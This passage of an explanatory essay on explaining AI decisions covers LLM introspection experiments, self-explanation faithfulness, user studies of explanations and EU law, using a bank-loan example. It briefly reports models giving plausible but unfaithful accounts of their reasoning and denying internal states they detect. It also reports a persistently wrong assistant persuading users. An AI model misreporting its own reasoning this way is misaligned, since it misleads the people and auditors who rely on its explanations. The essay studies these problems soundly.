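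Mayne and colleagues tested whether the models had used any special knowledge of themselves by replacing each explanation with one that a model from another family (such as Claude 4.5 instead of GPT-5) had written for the same answer. The original explanations did better in every model family, by 1.7 to 4.3 percentage points. This is evidence of some self-knowledge, but the substitutes provided around nine-tenths of the gain. Another model could therefore supply most of what made the explanations useful by thinking of sensible reasons for the answer.

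Prediction is also a weaker standard than faithfulness to the computation. Claude's account of carrying the 1 would let anyone predict its answers to other sums almost perfectly, even if Claude computes them another way. Prediction may be enough for an applicant who wants to know what would get them a loan, but an auditor looking for a hidden reason needs an explanation that is faithful to the computation.

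### Do models have privileged access?

*In-Context Neurofeedback* (2026) explains privileged access with the example of hunger, which people can usually recognise in themselves without watching their own behaviour. A model would have privileged access to one of its states if it could learn about the state in a way that outsiders can't. Researchers disagree about what introspection requires. In *Does It Make Sense to Speak of Introspection in Large Language Models?* (2025), Comsa and Shanahan propose a "lightweight" definition that doesn't require such access. They report that, after writing a sentence, a model could correctly identify its temperature, a setting that controls how randomly it chooses words.

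In *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI*, Song, Lederman and colleagues (2025) propose a stricter definition, under which a process counts as introspection only if it is more reliable than any method available to an outsider with the same or less computation. When they repeated the temperature test, models judged their own temperature no better than that of other models. The models were apparently noticing that the text looked random, which an outsider could also do.

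Other comparisons between models and outsiders have produced conflicting results. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes an experiment in which Binder and colleagues trained one model to predict its own behaviour in hypothetical situations and a second model to predict the first one's behaviour. The first model's predictions were more accurate, although the second had learned from records of what the first one did. But when Song's group asked models whether sentences were grammatical, the models' judgements matched their own internal probabilities no better than they matched those of other models.

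Lindsey tried to settle the matter by putting a known state into the model. He recorded Claude's internal activity in response to "Tell me about" followed by a word such as "bread", then subtracted the average activity for other words, which left a pattern that represented the word. He told the model that researchers might inject a thought, added the pattern to its activity in some trials, and asked whether it noticed anything. To succeed, the model had to identify the thought correctly and report noticing one before it wrote the word, so it couldn't have noticed the injection just by seeing the word in its own text.

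Claude Opus 4.1 succeeded in about 20% of trials at the best settings, and it never reported a thought in 100 trials without an injection. Its answers to unrelated yes-or-no questions stayed the same, so the injections weren't simply making it say "yes" more often. In one failed trial, after an injection of "ocean", the model denied noticing anything and added that the ocean remained calm. When Lindsey asked only whether it was experiencing anything unusual, without mentioning injections, 2 of 50 replies suggested that it had recognised the injected thought. Even successful replies contained details that the experiment couldn't verify, such as a thought feeling "overly intense".

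Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, point out that a model could pass the injection test by noticing that something is odd, without recognising that the oddity is internal. They added trials in which they left the model's internal activity unchanged and told it in the prompt that it was obsessed with a concept. Llama-3.1-70B and Qwen-3-32B passed the original test about as well as Claude had, but they also reported these prompts as injected thoughts. The models still couldn't tell the prompts from real injections when the researchers offered "the text was manipulated" as an answer.

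Singh and colleagues also re-examined experiments in which models learned to predict labels that researchers had derived from the models' own activity. A simple classifier that saw only the input words predicted the labels at least as well. When the labels had nothing to do with the meaning of the text, the models did little better than always giving the most common label. These experiments provide no good evidence of privileged access. The injection test is stronger because the words in the prompt don't reveal the injected concept. Singh and colleagues couldn't run their version of the test on the Claude models Lindsey had used, so those models might have passed it.

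*Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) looked for the circuit involved, mainly in Google's Gemma3-27B. Some features respond to many kinds of disturbance and suppress other features that would make the model answer "No" by default. Naming the concept depends on largely separate parts in later layers. This looks like a general alarm combined with a way of reading out the content, which partly supports Singh and colleagues' interpretation, but it is a real causal route from an internal state to a report. Before the training that teaches a model to behave as an assistant, the circuit was absent, and Gemma claimed to detect a thought about 40% of the time whether or not there was one.

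The same training may also teach models to deny having internal states. When the researchers removed the part of Gemma's activity associated with refusing requests, detection rose from 10.8% to 63.8%, while false alarms rose from 0% to 7.3%. In *Latent Introspection*, Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues (2026) found a similar effect in a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model, which normally denied injections even though its middle layers contained signs that it had detected them. After the model read a document arguing that AI introspection is possible, detection rose from 0.3% to 39.9%, while false alarms rose by only 0.6 percentage points. A model's denial is therefore weak evidence that the internal state it denies is absent.

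None of this would help a refused loan applicant much in understanding the decision, because detecting a pattern that a researcher has inserted is a narrower task than identifying which of many ordinary influences led to a refusal.

### Training models to describe their computations

If ordinary training doesn't reward faithful self-explanation, developers could add training that does. In *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2025) used standard extraction methods to get correct answers about a model, then trained copies of the model to give those answers. In one task, the model was given a question with a hint and had to predict whether removing the hint would change its answer, and to what. In another, it had to predict the effect of replacing part of its internal activity. The researchers also trained a different model, Llama-3.1-8B, to answer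 the same questions about Qwen3-8B.

| Explainer of Qwen3-8B | Effect of removing a hint, fully correct | Effect of changing internal activity, fully correct |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, trained to explain | 83.4% | 64.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, trained to explain | 58.1% | 54.1% |
| Qwen3-8B, without this training | 8.9% | 5.0% |

Training made by far the largest difference. Before training, Qwen answered that the hint mattered in only 8.6% of cases, although the researchers had chosen the questions so that it mattered in about half. After the same training, Qwen did considerably better than Llama, which suggests that Qwen was using some information about itself.

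That information may not be available only to the model itself. In a third task, models described what activates particular internal features of Llama-3.1-8B. Llama-3.1-8B scored 76.2 out of 100, while its close relative Llama-3-8B scored 77.0. The much larger Llama-3.1-70B scored between 63.9 and 74.1, depending on how the researchers connected the two models. An explainer seems to need internal activity similar to the target's, which a close relative can also have. Even the models that explained themselves were describing an earlier version of themselves, because training had changed them.

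This approach still needs independent extraction to supply the correct answers. If the extraction method is wrong, the model will learn to repeat the method's mistakes fluently. Plunkett and colleagues avoided this problem by training models to make choices using randomly generated weights for different factors, so they knew the correct answers in advance. They found that the models reported those weights accurately. A bank could train a model to count income three times as heavily as credit history, then check whether the model reported this. Singh and colleagues note that such reports may come from stored knowledge instead of observation of a decision as it happens. The model might then report its usual weights correctly but be wrong about the one application it had treated differently.

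Li and colleagues recommend checking self-descriptions with more rigorous methods when the stakes are high. They also warn that better self-descriptions could lead people to trust models too much.

### People misreport their reasons too

In 1977, the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson showed that people often give plausible but incorrect reasons for their choices. In one of their studies, shoppers compared four identical pairs of stockings and tended to prefer the pair on the far right, but none mentioned its position as a reason. Turpin's models similarly favoured the first option without mentioning its position. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (2026) draws this comparison with human rationalisation but warns against concluding that language models think like people.

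The comparison with people counts against the objection that AI systems can't explain themselves accurately but people can. It also suggests that models misreport their reasons partly because they learned to explain from human text, which includes many mistaken explanations people gave of their own behavior.

But the comparison with people doesn't make a model's explanation any more reliable. Besides asking decision-makers about their motives, courts and employers look at records, compare similar cases and hear appeals. If a bank's loan officers rejected applicants from one postcode and sincerely blamed credit history, an investigator would compare applicants with similar finances from different postcodes. With a language model, the investigator could also change the postcode on the original application and run it again.

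## Whether success in one process carries over to the next

Success in one process probably makes success in the next more likely, but does not guarantee it. A bank could check every finding about its loan model and still send letters that applicants misread. Applicants could understand their letters perfectly and be no better at getting a wrong decision changed. Researchers have to measure how much success in one process helps the next, and their results so far are mixed.

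### What each test can show

Sokol and Vogt (2024), in *What Does Evaluation of Explainable Artificial Intelligence Actually Tell Us?*, describe a scheme that sorts tests by whether they examine the explanatory information a method produces, people's understanding, or the goals the explanation should serve (desiderata).

| What researchers test | Process | Typical test | A question for the bank |
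|---|---|---|---|
| Explanatory information | Extraction | Faithfulness metrics | Does the model really give this applicant 90 points with low debt? |
| Understanding | Communication and understanding | Predicting the system's outputs, comprehension questions | Can the applicant tell whether we would lend to someone with low debt and an unsteady income? |
| Desiderata | Use | Accuracy of decisions, reliance on advice, success in contesting a decision | Does an applicant whose debt we recorded wrongly get it corrected? |

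The table has no separate rows for posing the question or for selection. An irrelevant finding, such as the 10 points for a long credit history, can pass any test of faithfulness. Researchers would notice that it is irrelevant only by looking at what people do with the explanation.

The boundary between the first two rows is debatable. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* treats people's ability to predict a model's behaviour as a special case of faithfulness. But an explanation can support good predictions without being faithful, as with Claude's story about carrying the 1, so it seems better to count prediction as a test of whether people understand a system's behaviour.

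Finale Doshi-Velez and Been Kim proposed another classification in 2017, based on how realistic a test is. In application-grounded evaluation, people do the real task, such as loan officers deciding on actual applications. In human-grounded evaluation, people do a simplified task, such as volunteers guessing how the model would treat invented applicants. Functionally grounded evaluation involves no people and uses a formal measure as a stand-in. Stefanowski reports that functionally grounded evaluation dominates the literature and that few papers include user studies.

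A study can involve people without testing their understanding. In a survey that Stefanowski describes, 148 people looked at heatmaps for photographs of animals and picked the best ones. The ProtoPNet method scored highest with 1,045 points, ahead of two others with 763 and 643. People's choices were related to the features they expected to matter, such as a zebra's stripes. The survey therefore measured how plausible the heatmaps seemed, and ProtoPNet could still have been wrong about which features the network used.

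### Testing the parts separately

Sokol and Vogt want researchers to test explanation systems the way engineers test software. Engineers check each component, then groups of components, then the whole program, and finally whether the program meets its users' needs. Even a single explanation method such as LIME has three parts that a developer can change independently: how it represents the features, how it samples altered copies of the input, and how it generates the explanation from those copies. If researchers test only the finished system and users do badly with it, the researchers can't tell which part to fix.

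Separate tests also catch a more dangerous result, a false explanation that does well when tested with people. The clerk who blamed a short credit history would do well in a study of whether applicants find explanations clear. Checking the clerk's claim against the model would show that it was false before any applicant heard it.

Sokol and Vogt think their approach would also save work. Someone who invents a new way of finding counterfactual explanations would need to check only the algorithm, since other researchers have already tested counterfactuals with people. This is doubtful, because they stress that results from user studies often don't carry over to a new setting. Two methods of finding counterfactuals can also recommend quite different changes to the same applicant, and one set of changes may be far easier to understand or act on.

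An explanation can fail even when each of its parts passes its own test. "We refused you because your debt is high" can be true and clear but still mislead an applicant who also has an unsteady income. Testing the parts separately helps locate faults, but it can't replace testing the whole explanation with the people who will receive it.

### Do automatic metrics predict usefulness?

Dembinsky and colleagues sorted the metrics they found for evaluating explanations into 41 groups, which measure qualities such as fidelity (agreement with the model), parsimony (brevity) and continuity (similar explanations for similar inputs). These metrics are easy to compute, and anyone can recalculate them. Their value to a bank depends on whether explanations that score well also help people more.

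High scores don't guarantee a correct explanation. Stefanowski cites experiments in which Riccardo Guidotti compared explanations with known answers. Methods that use rules to explain a model missed some of the features in the true rule as the number of features grew, and Guidotti warned against relying on high fidelity alone. Similarly, the rule "approve if debt is low" could match nearly all of the bank's decisions while leaving out income.

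To test whether metrics predict usefulness, researchers need a way to measure usefulness. A common measure is simulatability, which is how well someone can predict a model's outputs with the help of its explanations. Experiments with people are slow, so many researchers give the explanations to a program instead. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) trains one program with explanations and another without them. It uses the first program's gain in accuracy over the second to approximate how useful the explanations are to people, because earlier work found a positive correlation between simulatability and people's own evaluations.

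*ConSim* (2025) directly measured how eleven metrics of complexity and faithfulness for concept-based explanations correlate with simulatability. It used Spearman's rank correlation, which shows how similarly two measures rank things. Explanations from three of the tested methods significantly improved the recipients' predictions compared with no explanation. But the recipients were again programs, so even a perfect correlation would show only that a metric predicts what helps a program.

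Programs may also be poor substitutes for people. *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (2026) found that language models can ignore the explanation and answer from prior knowledge of the task. A language model with general knowledge of banks might guess that this one wants a steady income and low debt. It would then predict all eight decisions correctly without using the explanation, so the measured gain would be zero however good the explanation was. Hiding the names of the possible answers prevents some of this guessing, but an explanation can then score well just by helping the program work out the hidden names.

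Sokol and Vogt doubt that simulated users can produce any meaningful results, because each setting in which people use explanations is so particular. That seems too pessimistic, because a program that actually uses the explanations could help researchers discard the worst methods before they recruit anyone. To rely on simulated users for more than that, researchers would have to give people and programs the same explanations and task, and check that the methods rank in a similar order for both. A close match on loan decisions wouldn't show that the two would also match on medical images.

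### Satisfied by an empty explanation

In a 1978 experiment, Ellen Langer and colleagues asked people to let someone go ahead of them at a copying machine. When the favour was small, people often agreed if they heard a reason, even an empty one such as needing to make copies. Explanations that give no information are now called placebic. If applicants find them as satisfying as real ones, a bank can't use a satisfaction survey to find out whether its letters work.

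In *Not All Explanations are Created Equal* (2025), Joe Shymanski, Jacob Brue and Sandip Sen compared placebic explanations with no explanations and with "actionable" ones, which give people new information they can use. Participants practised on chess puzzles, and after a mistake a program recommended a move. The placebic explanation was "This move is the most advantageous", which participants already knew. The actionable one identified the tactic, such as a pawn attacking both the king and the rook. Participants then solved test puzzles without help and rated their satisfaction.

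In the later experiment, *Beyond Satisfaction* (Shymanski, Brue and Sen, 2025), 189 people in three groups of 63 chose when invented people should start claiming Social Security, the US state pension, to get the most money over their lifetimes. After each of ten practice cases, everyone saw the best answer. The placebic group also read statements such as "Filing at 70 produces the most benefits in the long run". The actionable group learned why the answer was best, for example that someone with a long life ahead should claim later to get larger monthly payments. Everyone then completed ten test cases without explanations.

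| Average result in the test | No explanation | Placebic | Actionable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chess score (higher is better) | 0.110 | 0.102 | 0.129 |
| Pension error in years (lower is better) | 2.87 | 3.05 | 2.52 |

In both experiments, people who had received actionable explanations did significantly better in the test than those who had received placebic ones. Their advantage over people who had received no explanation was not significant in chess. In the pension task, it was significant for the bonus payments people earned but not for their average error.

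Participants' satisfaction ratings didn't show this difference. In the pension task, the placebic and actionable groups were equally satisfied with the program, to within half a point on a seven-point scale. The chess experiment found no significant differences in satisfaction either, but it was too small to show that the groups were equally satisfied.

Some of people's ratings were related to how well they performed. In the pension task, those who made smaller errors were more satisfied with the practice section (satisfaction and error correlated at −0.39) and thought the explanations had helped them more (−0.32). Satisfaction with the program itself was almost unrelated to error (−0.07). A bank might therefore learn more by asking "Did this letter prepare you to apply again?" than by asking "Were you happy with our service?", though a test would be better than either.

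The chess result deserves less weight than the pension result, because the pension experiment was larger and simpler to interpret. The chess score combined speed with the number of moves, and the researchers discarded unfinished, very slow and very inaccurate attempts. This left 208 of 371 test attempts, from 70 people, and the people who dropped out may have differed between groups.

Shymanski and colleagues expected both experiments to support the popular idea that any explanation pleases people more than none, but neither did. The researchers wrote the explanations themselves, and these taught people about chess and pensions, not how a black-box model works. The results show that satisfaction can fail to reflect a real difference in learning. They don't show how often this happens with explanations of AI systems, although people's tendency to overestimate their own understanding suggests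 that the problem isn't limited to pensions.

### Following advice more often

Many studies of use give people advice from an AI system and ask them to make the final decision. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) uses a common definition of appropriate reliance, which is telling correct advice from incorrect advice and acting accordingly. Over-reliance is accepting wrong advice, and under-reliance is rejecting correct advice.

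Accuracy alone can't show whether people rely on advice appropriately. Suppose that the system is right in a share *p* of cases, and that people follow a share *a* of its correct advice and successfully correct a share *r* of its wrong advice. Then

accuracy = *p* × *a* + (1 − *p*) × *r*

If a system is right 75% of the time, someone who accepts all its answers without checking them is also right 75% of the time. So an explanation that only makes people more willing to accept the system's answers will usually raise their accuracy, even if they get worse at catching its mistakes.

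*When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (Mishra, Holstein and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which 240 people judged used-car prices with advice from a system that was right 75% of the time. Some participants also read explanations in ordinary language. Some saw the two separate assessments behind the advice, one based on photographs of the car and the other on its specifications.

| What participants saw | Followed correct advice | Overrode wrong advice | Accuracy |
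|---|---|---|---|
| Advice only | 68% | 44% | 61.8% |
| Advice and separate assessments | 72% | 36% | 63.1% |
| Advice and explanations | 72% | 40% | 63.9% |
| All of these | 77% | 35% | 66.9% |

Overall, explanations raised accuracy by about three percentage points. People who received them followed 74.6% of the correct advice instead of 69.9%, which added 3.5 points. They also overrode slightly less of the wrong advice (37.7% instead of 40.0%), which lowered accuracy by about 0.6 points, although a difference that small could be due to chance. Mishra and colleagues found no evidence that explanations helped people tell good advice from bad. Even the most successful group would have been more accurate if it had accepted all the advice.

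When the two separate assessments agreed, showing them made people follow more of the correct advice (80.0% instead of 70.8%) and override less of the wrong advice (25.0% instead of 37.5%). When they disagreed, showing them made almost no difference. Participants apparently took agreement as confirmation, but Mishra and colleagues had chosen the cars so that the system was right equally often whether or not the assessments agreed. Both assessments also came from the same AI model, so they could easily share a mistake.

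For the cars where the assessments agreed, this response raised accuracy by 3.8 points because the advice was usually right. If the system had been right only half the time and people had responded in the same way, their accuracy would have fallen by more than 1.5 points. A loan officer with a poor model would therefore do worse with this display, and a study that used a good model would not detect the problem.

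### The average effect of explanations

Each experiment uses particular tasks and systems, so it helps to combine results from several experiments. Meta-analyses usually report Hedges' *g*, which is the difference between two averages divided by how much individual results typically vary. *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance* (Haag, 2026) combined 33 studies from 27 articles in which people chose between given options. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (Berger, Burton and colleagues, 2025) re-analysed 74 studies from an earlier meta-analysis to examine whether participants received outcome feedback, meaning they learned the right answer after each case.

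| Source | People with AI advice and explanations, compared with | *g* | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Haag | People with no help | 0.52 | 0.28 to 0.76 |
| Haag | People with AI advice only | 0.09 | 0.01 to 0.16 |
| Berger and colleagues | The better of person or AI alone, no feedback | −0.31 | −0.48 to −0.11 |
| Berger and colleagues | The better of person or AI alone, with feedback | 0.30 | −0.18 to 0.48 |

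Haag's figures suggest that most of the benefit comes from the advice and very little from the explanation. In the car experiment, participants' accuracy typically varied by about 11.5 percentage points, so an effect of 0.09 would be about one point. Even that may be an overestimate, because the effect was 0.28 in studies with a high risk of bias but only 0.05 in those with a low risk. Without the high-risk studies, the overall effect was 0.07 and no longer statistically significant.

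The type of explanation made no clear difference. Feature attributions had an effect of 0.11, examples 0.07 and counterfactuals −0.02, but these estimates are too uncertain to rank the types. Haag studied people who were deciding cases, so the result for counterfactuals is not evidence against giving them to loan applicants who want to change a decision about themselves.

The negative figure from Berger and colleagues shows that people given AI advice with explanations did worse than the person or the AI alone, whichever was better. It doesn't show that the explanations caused this, because people given advice without explanations often fall short of the same standard. When an AI system is more accurate than its users, any correct advice they reject brings the joint result below what the system would have achieved alone.

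### When explanations help

An average effect near zero can hide large effects in particular settings. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (Cohen, Feng and colleagues, 2026) found that explanations had no effect on accuracy in one task but greatly improved it in another.

The task where explanations didn't help was a visual puzzle in which people work out the missing panel in a pattern of shapes. Twenty-seven people answered each puzzle three times: alone, after seeing the AI's answer, and after seeing an explanation. Seeing the answer raised their accuracy from 37.0% to 49.8%, but the explanation didn't raise it further (48.8%). Their confidence, on a five-point scale, barely changed when they saw the answer (3.66 to 3.61) but rose to 3.81 after the explanation. In a second experiment with 100 people, no kind of explanation did significantly better than the AI's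 answer alone.

The other task used logic questions from the American law school entrance exam. Eighty people, 20 in each group, received ChatGPT-5's answers to questions chosen so that the model was right 60% of the time.

| What participants saw | Followed correct answers | Corrected wrong answers | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 62.5% | 27.5% | 48.5% |
| Answer and probabilities | 55.0% | 35.0% | 47.0% |
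| Answer and an expert's explanation | 68.3% | 36.2% | 55.5% |
| Answer and ChatGPT's explanation | 89.2% | 47.5% | 72.5% |

Unlike in the car experiment, ChatGPT's explanations helped people both follow more of the correct answers and correct more of the wrong ones. People who saw these explanations were the only group to beat the 60% that ChatGPT achieved alone. They also gave their explanations the highest ratings for clarity, so here the most satisfying explanations also led to the best performance. Still, they left more than half of the wrong answers uncorrected, and with only 20 people per group, the true benefit could be much smaller.

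One likely reason for the difference is that a careful reader can notice when a step in a written argument about logic doesn't follow, and look for another answer. A description of shapes in a puzzle may be harder to check, and an explanation of why a system labels a car overpriced gives the reader no new evidence about the car. Mishra and colleagues suggest something similar about their own results. These experiments didn't vary how easily people could check an explanation while keeping everything else the same, so this remains a plausible hypothesis.

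An explanation also needs to give people information they don't already have. *Explanations are a Means to an End* (2025) re-analysed two earlier studies. In one, people tried to spot deceptive texts, and all three kinds of explanation reliably improved their decisions. In the other, people judged whether texts were positive or negative, and explanations helped little. The analysis found that the explanations in this second study contained almost no useful information beyond what people's own judgements already reflected. The paper recommends first testing people without explanations, then choosing explanations that fill the gaps. A bank that tested its loan officers this way might find that they already notice high debt but overlook outdated records, in which case highlighting debt in every report would not help them.

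Feedback may also matter. Berger and colleagues found that, in studies with explanations, results were about 0.6 better when participants also received feedback. Without explanations, feedback made no clear difference. Someone who learns the right answer after each case can notice which explanations tend to come with mistakes. But only 24 of the 370 results combined explanations with feedback, and no study varied feedback experimentally, so the studies with and without it may have differed in other ways. Loan officers would also have to wait years for feedback, and would get none about the people they refused.

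Feedback doesn't fully protect people from a persuasive system either. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) tested language models that argued for answers to scientific reasoning questions. People who received feedback became more wary of an assistant that kept misleading them, but after four errors in a row it still persuaded them 61% of the time.

### An explanation that the law accepts

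Refused applicants may want to contest the decision, and European law treats this as one of the main purposes of an explanation. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (case C-203/22), the February 2025 ruling on the refused phone contract, the EU's highest court held that people can demand an intelligible account of "the procedure and principles actually applied" to their data. It linked this to their right under the GDPR to give their point of view and challenge an automated decision. A bank therefore has to succeed at both extraction, to give a faithful account of what was "actually applied", and communication, to make that account clear.

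Article 86 of the EU's AI Act gives people a separate right to ask for a clear and meaningful explanation when an organisation uses a high-risk AI system to make a decision that significantly affects them. The explanation covers the system's role and the main elements of the decision. Assessing people's creditworthiness generally counts as high-risk. The Act's general start date was 2 August 2026, but an amendment postponed the duties for high-risk systems of this kind to 2 December 2027. Because Article 86 depends on a system counting as high-risk, applicants may not be able to rely on it before then. It also applies only where other EU law doesn't already provide the same right.

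Suppose our bank writes, "A model scored your income, debt and credit history. With low debt, you would have got the loan." This explanation is faithful and easy to understand, and it would probably come close to meeting both requirements. How much it helps someone contest the refusal depends on their complaint. An applicant who has already repaid the debt needs to know what figure the bank used and where it came from. One who thinks the policy is unfair needs the bank's reasons for it. One who suspects discrimination needs to know how the bank treated other people, and no explanation of a single refusal can show that.

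A defender of the law could reply that the letter doesn't have to do all this. The GDPR also lets people obtain a copy of their data, have mistakes corrected and ask for a human to review certain automated decisions, and regulators can compare large numbers of cases. On this view, the letter only has to direct the applicant to the debt figure. This defence is reasonable in the case of the applicant with the outdated record, provided they know about the other rights and have time to use them. It is weaker in the case of the applicant who suspects discrimination, because the letter wouldn't help them judge whether a complaint to the regulator was worthwhile.

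Researchers could test how well such letters work by giving volunteers invented loan files, some with a planted mistake, and counting how many people find the mistake and get the refusal overturned. One group would receive the bank's letter and another a placebo letter that gives no specific reason, such as "Our model considered all your details and found that you did not qualify." If both groups caught the same number of mistakes, the bank's letter would be legally sound but would not help people contest a refusal.
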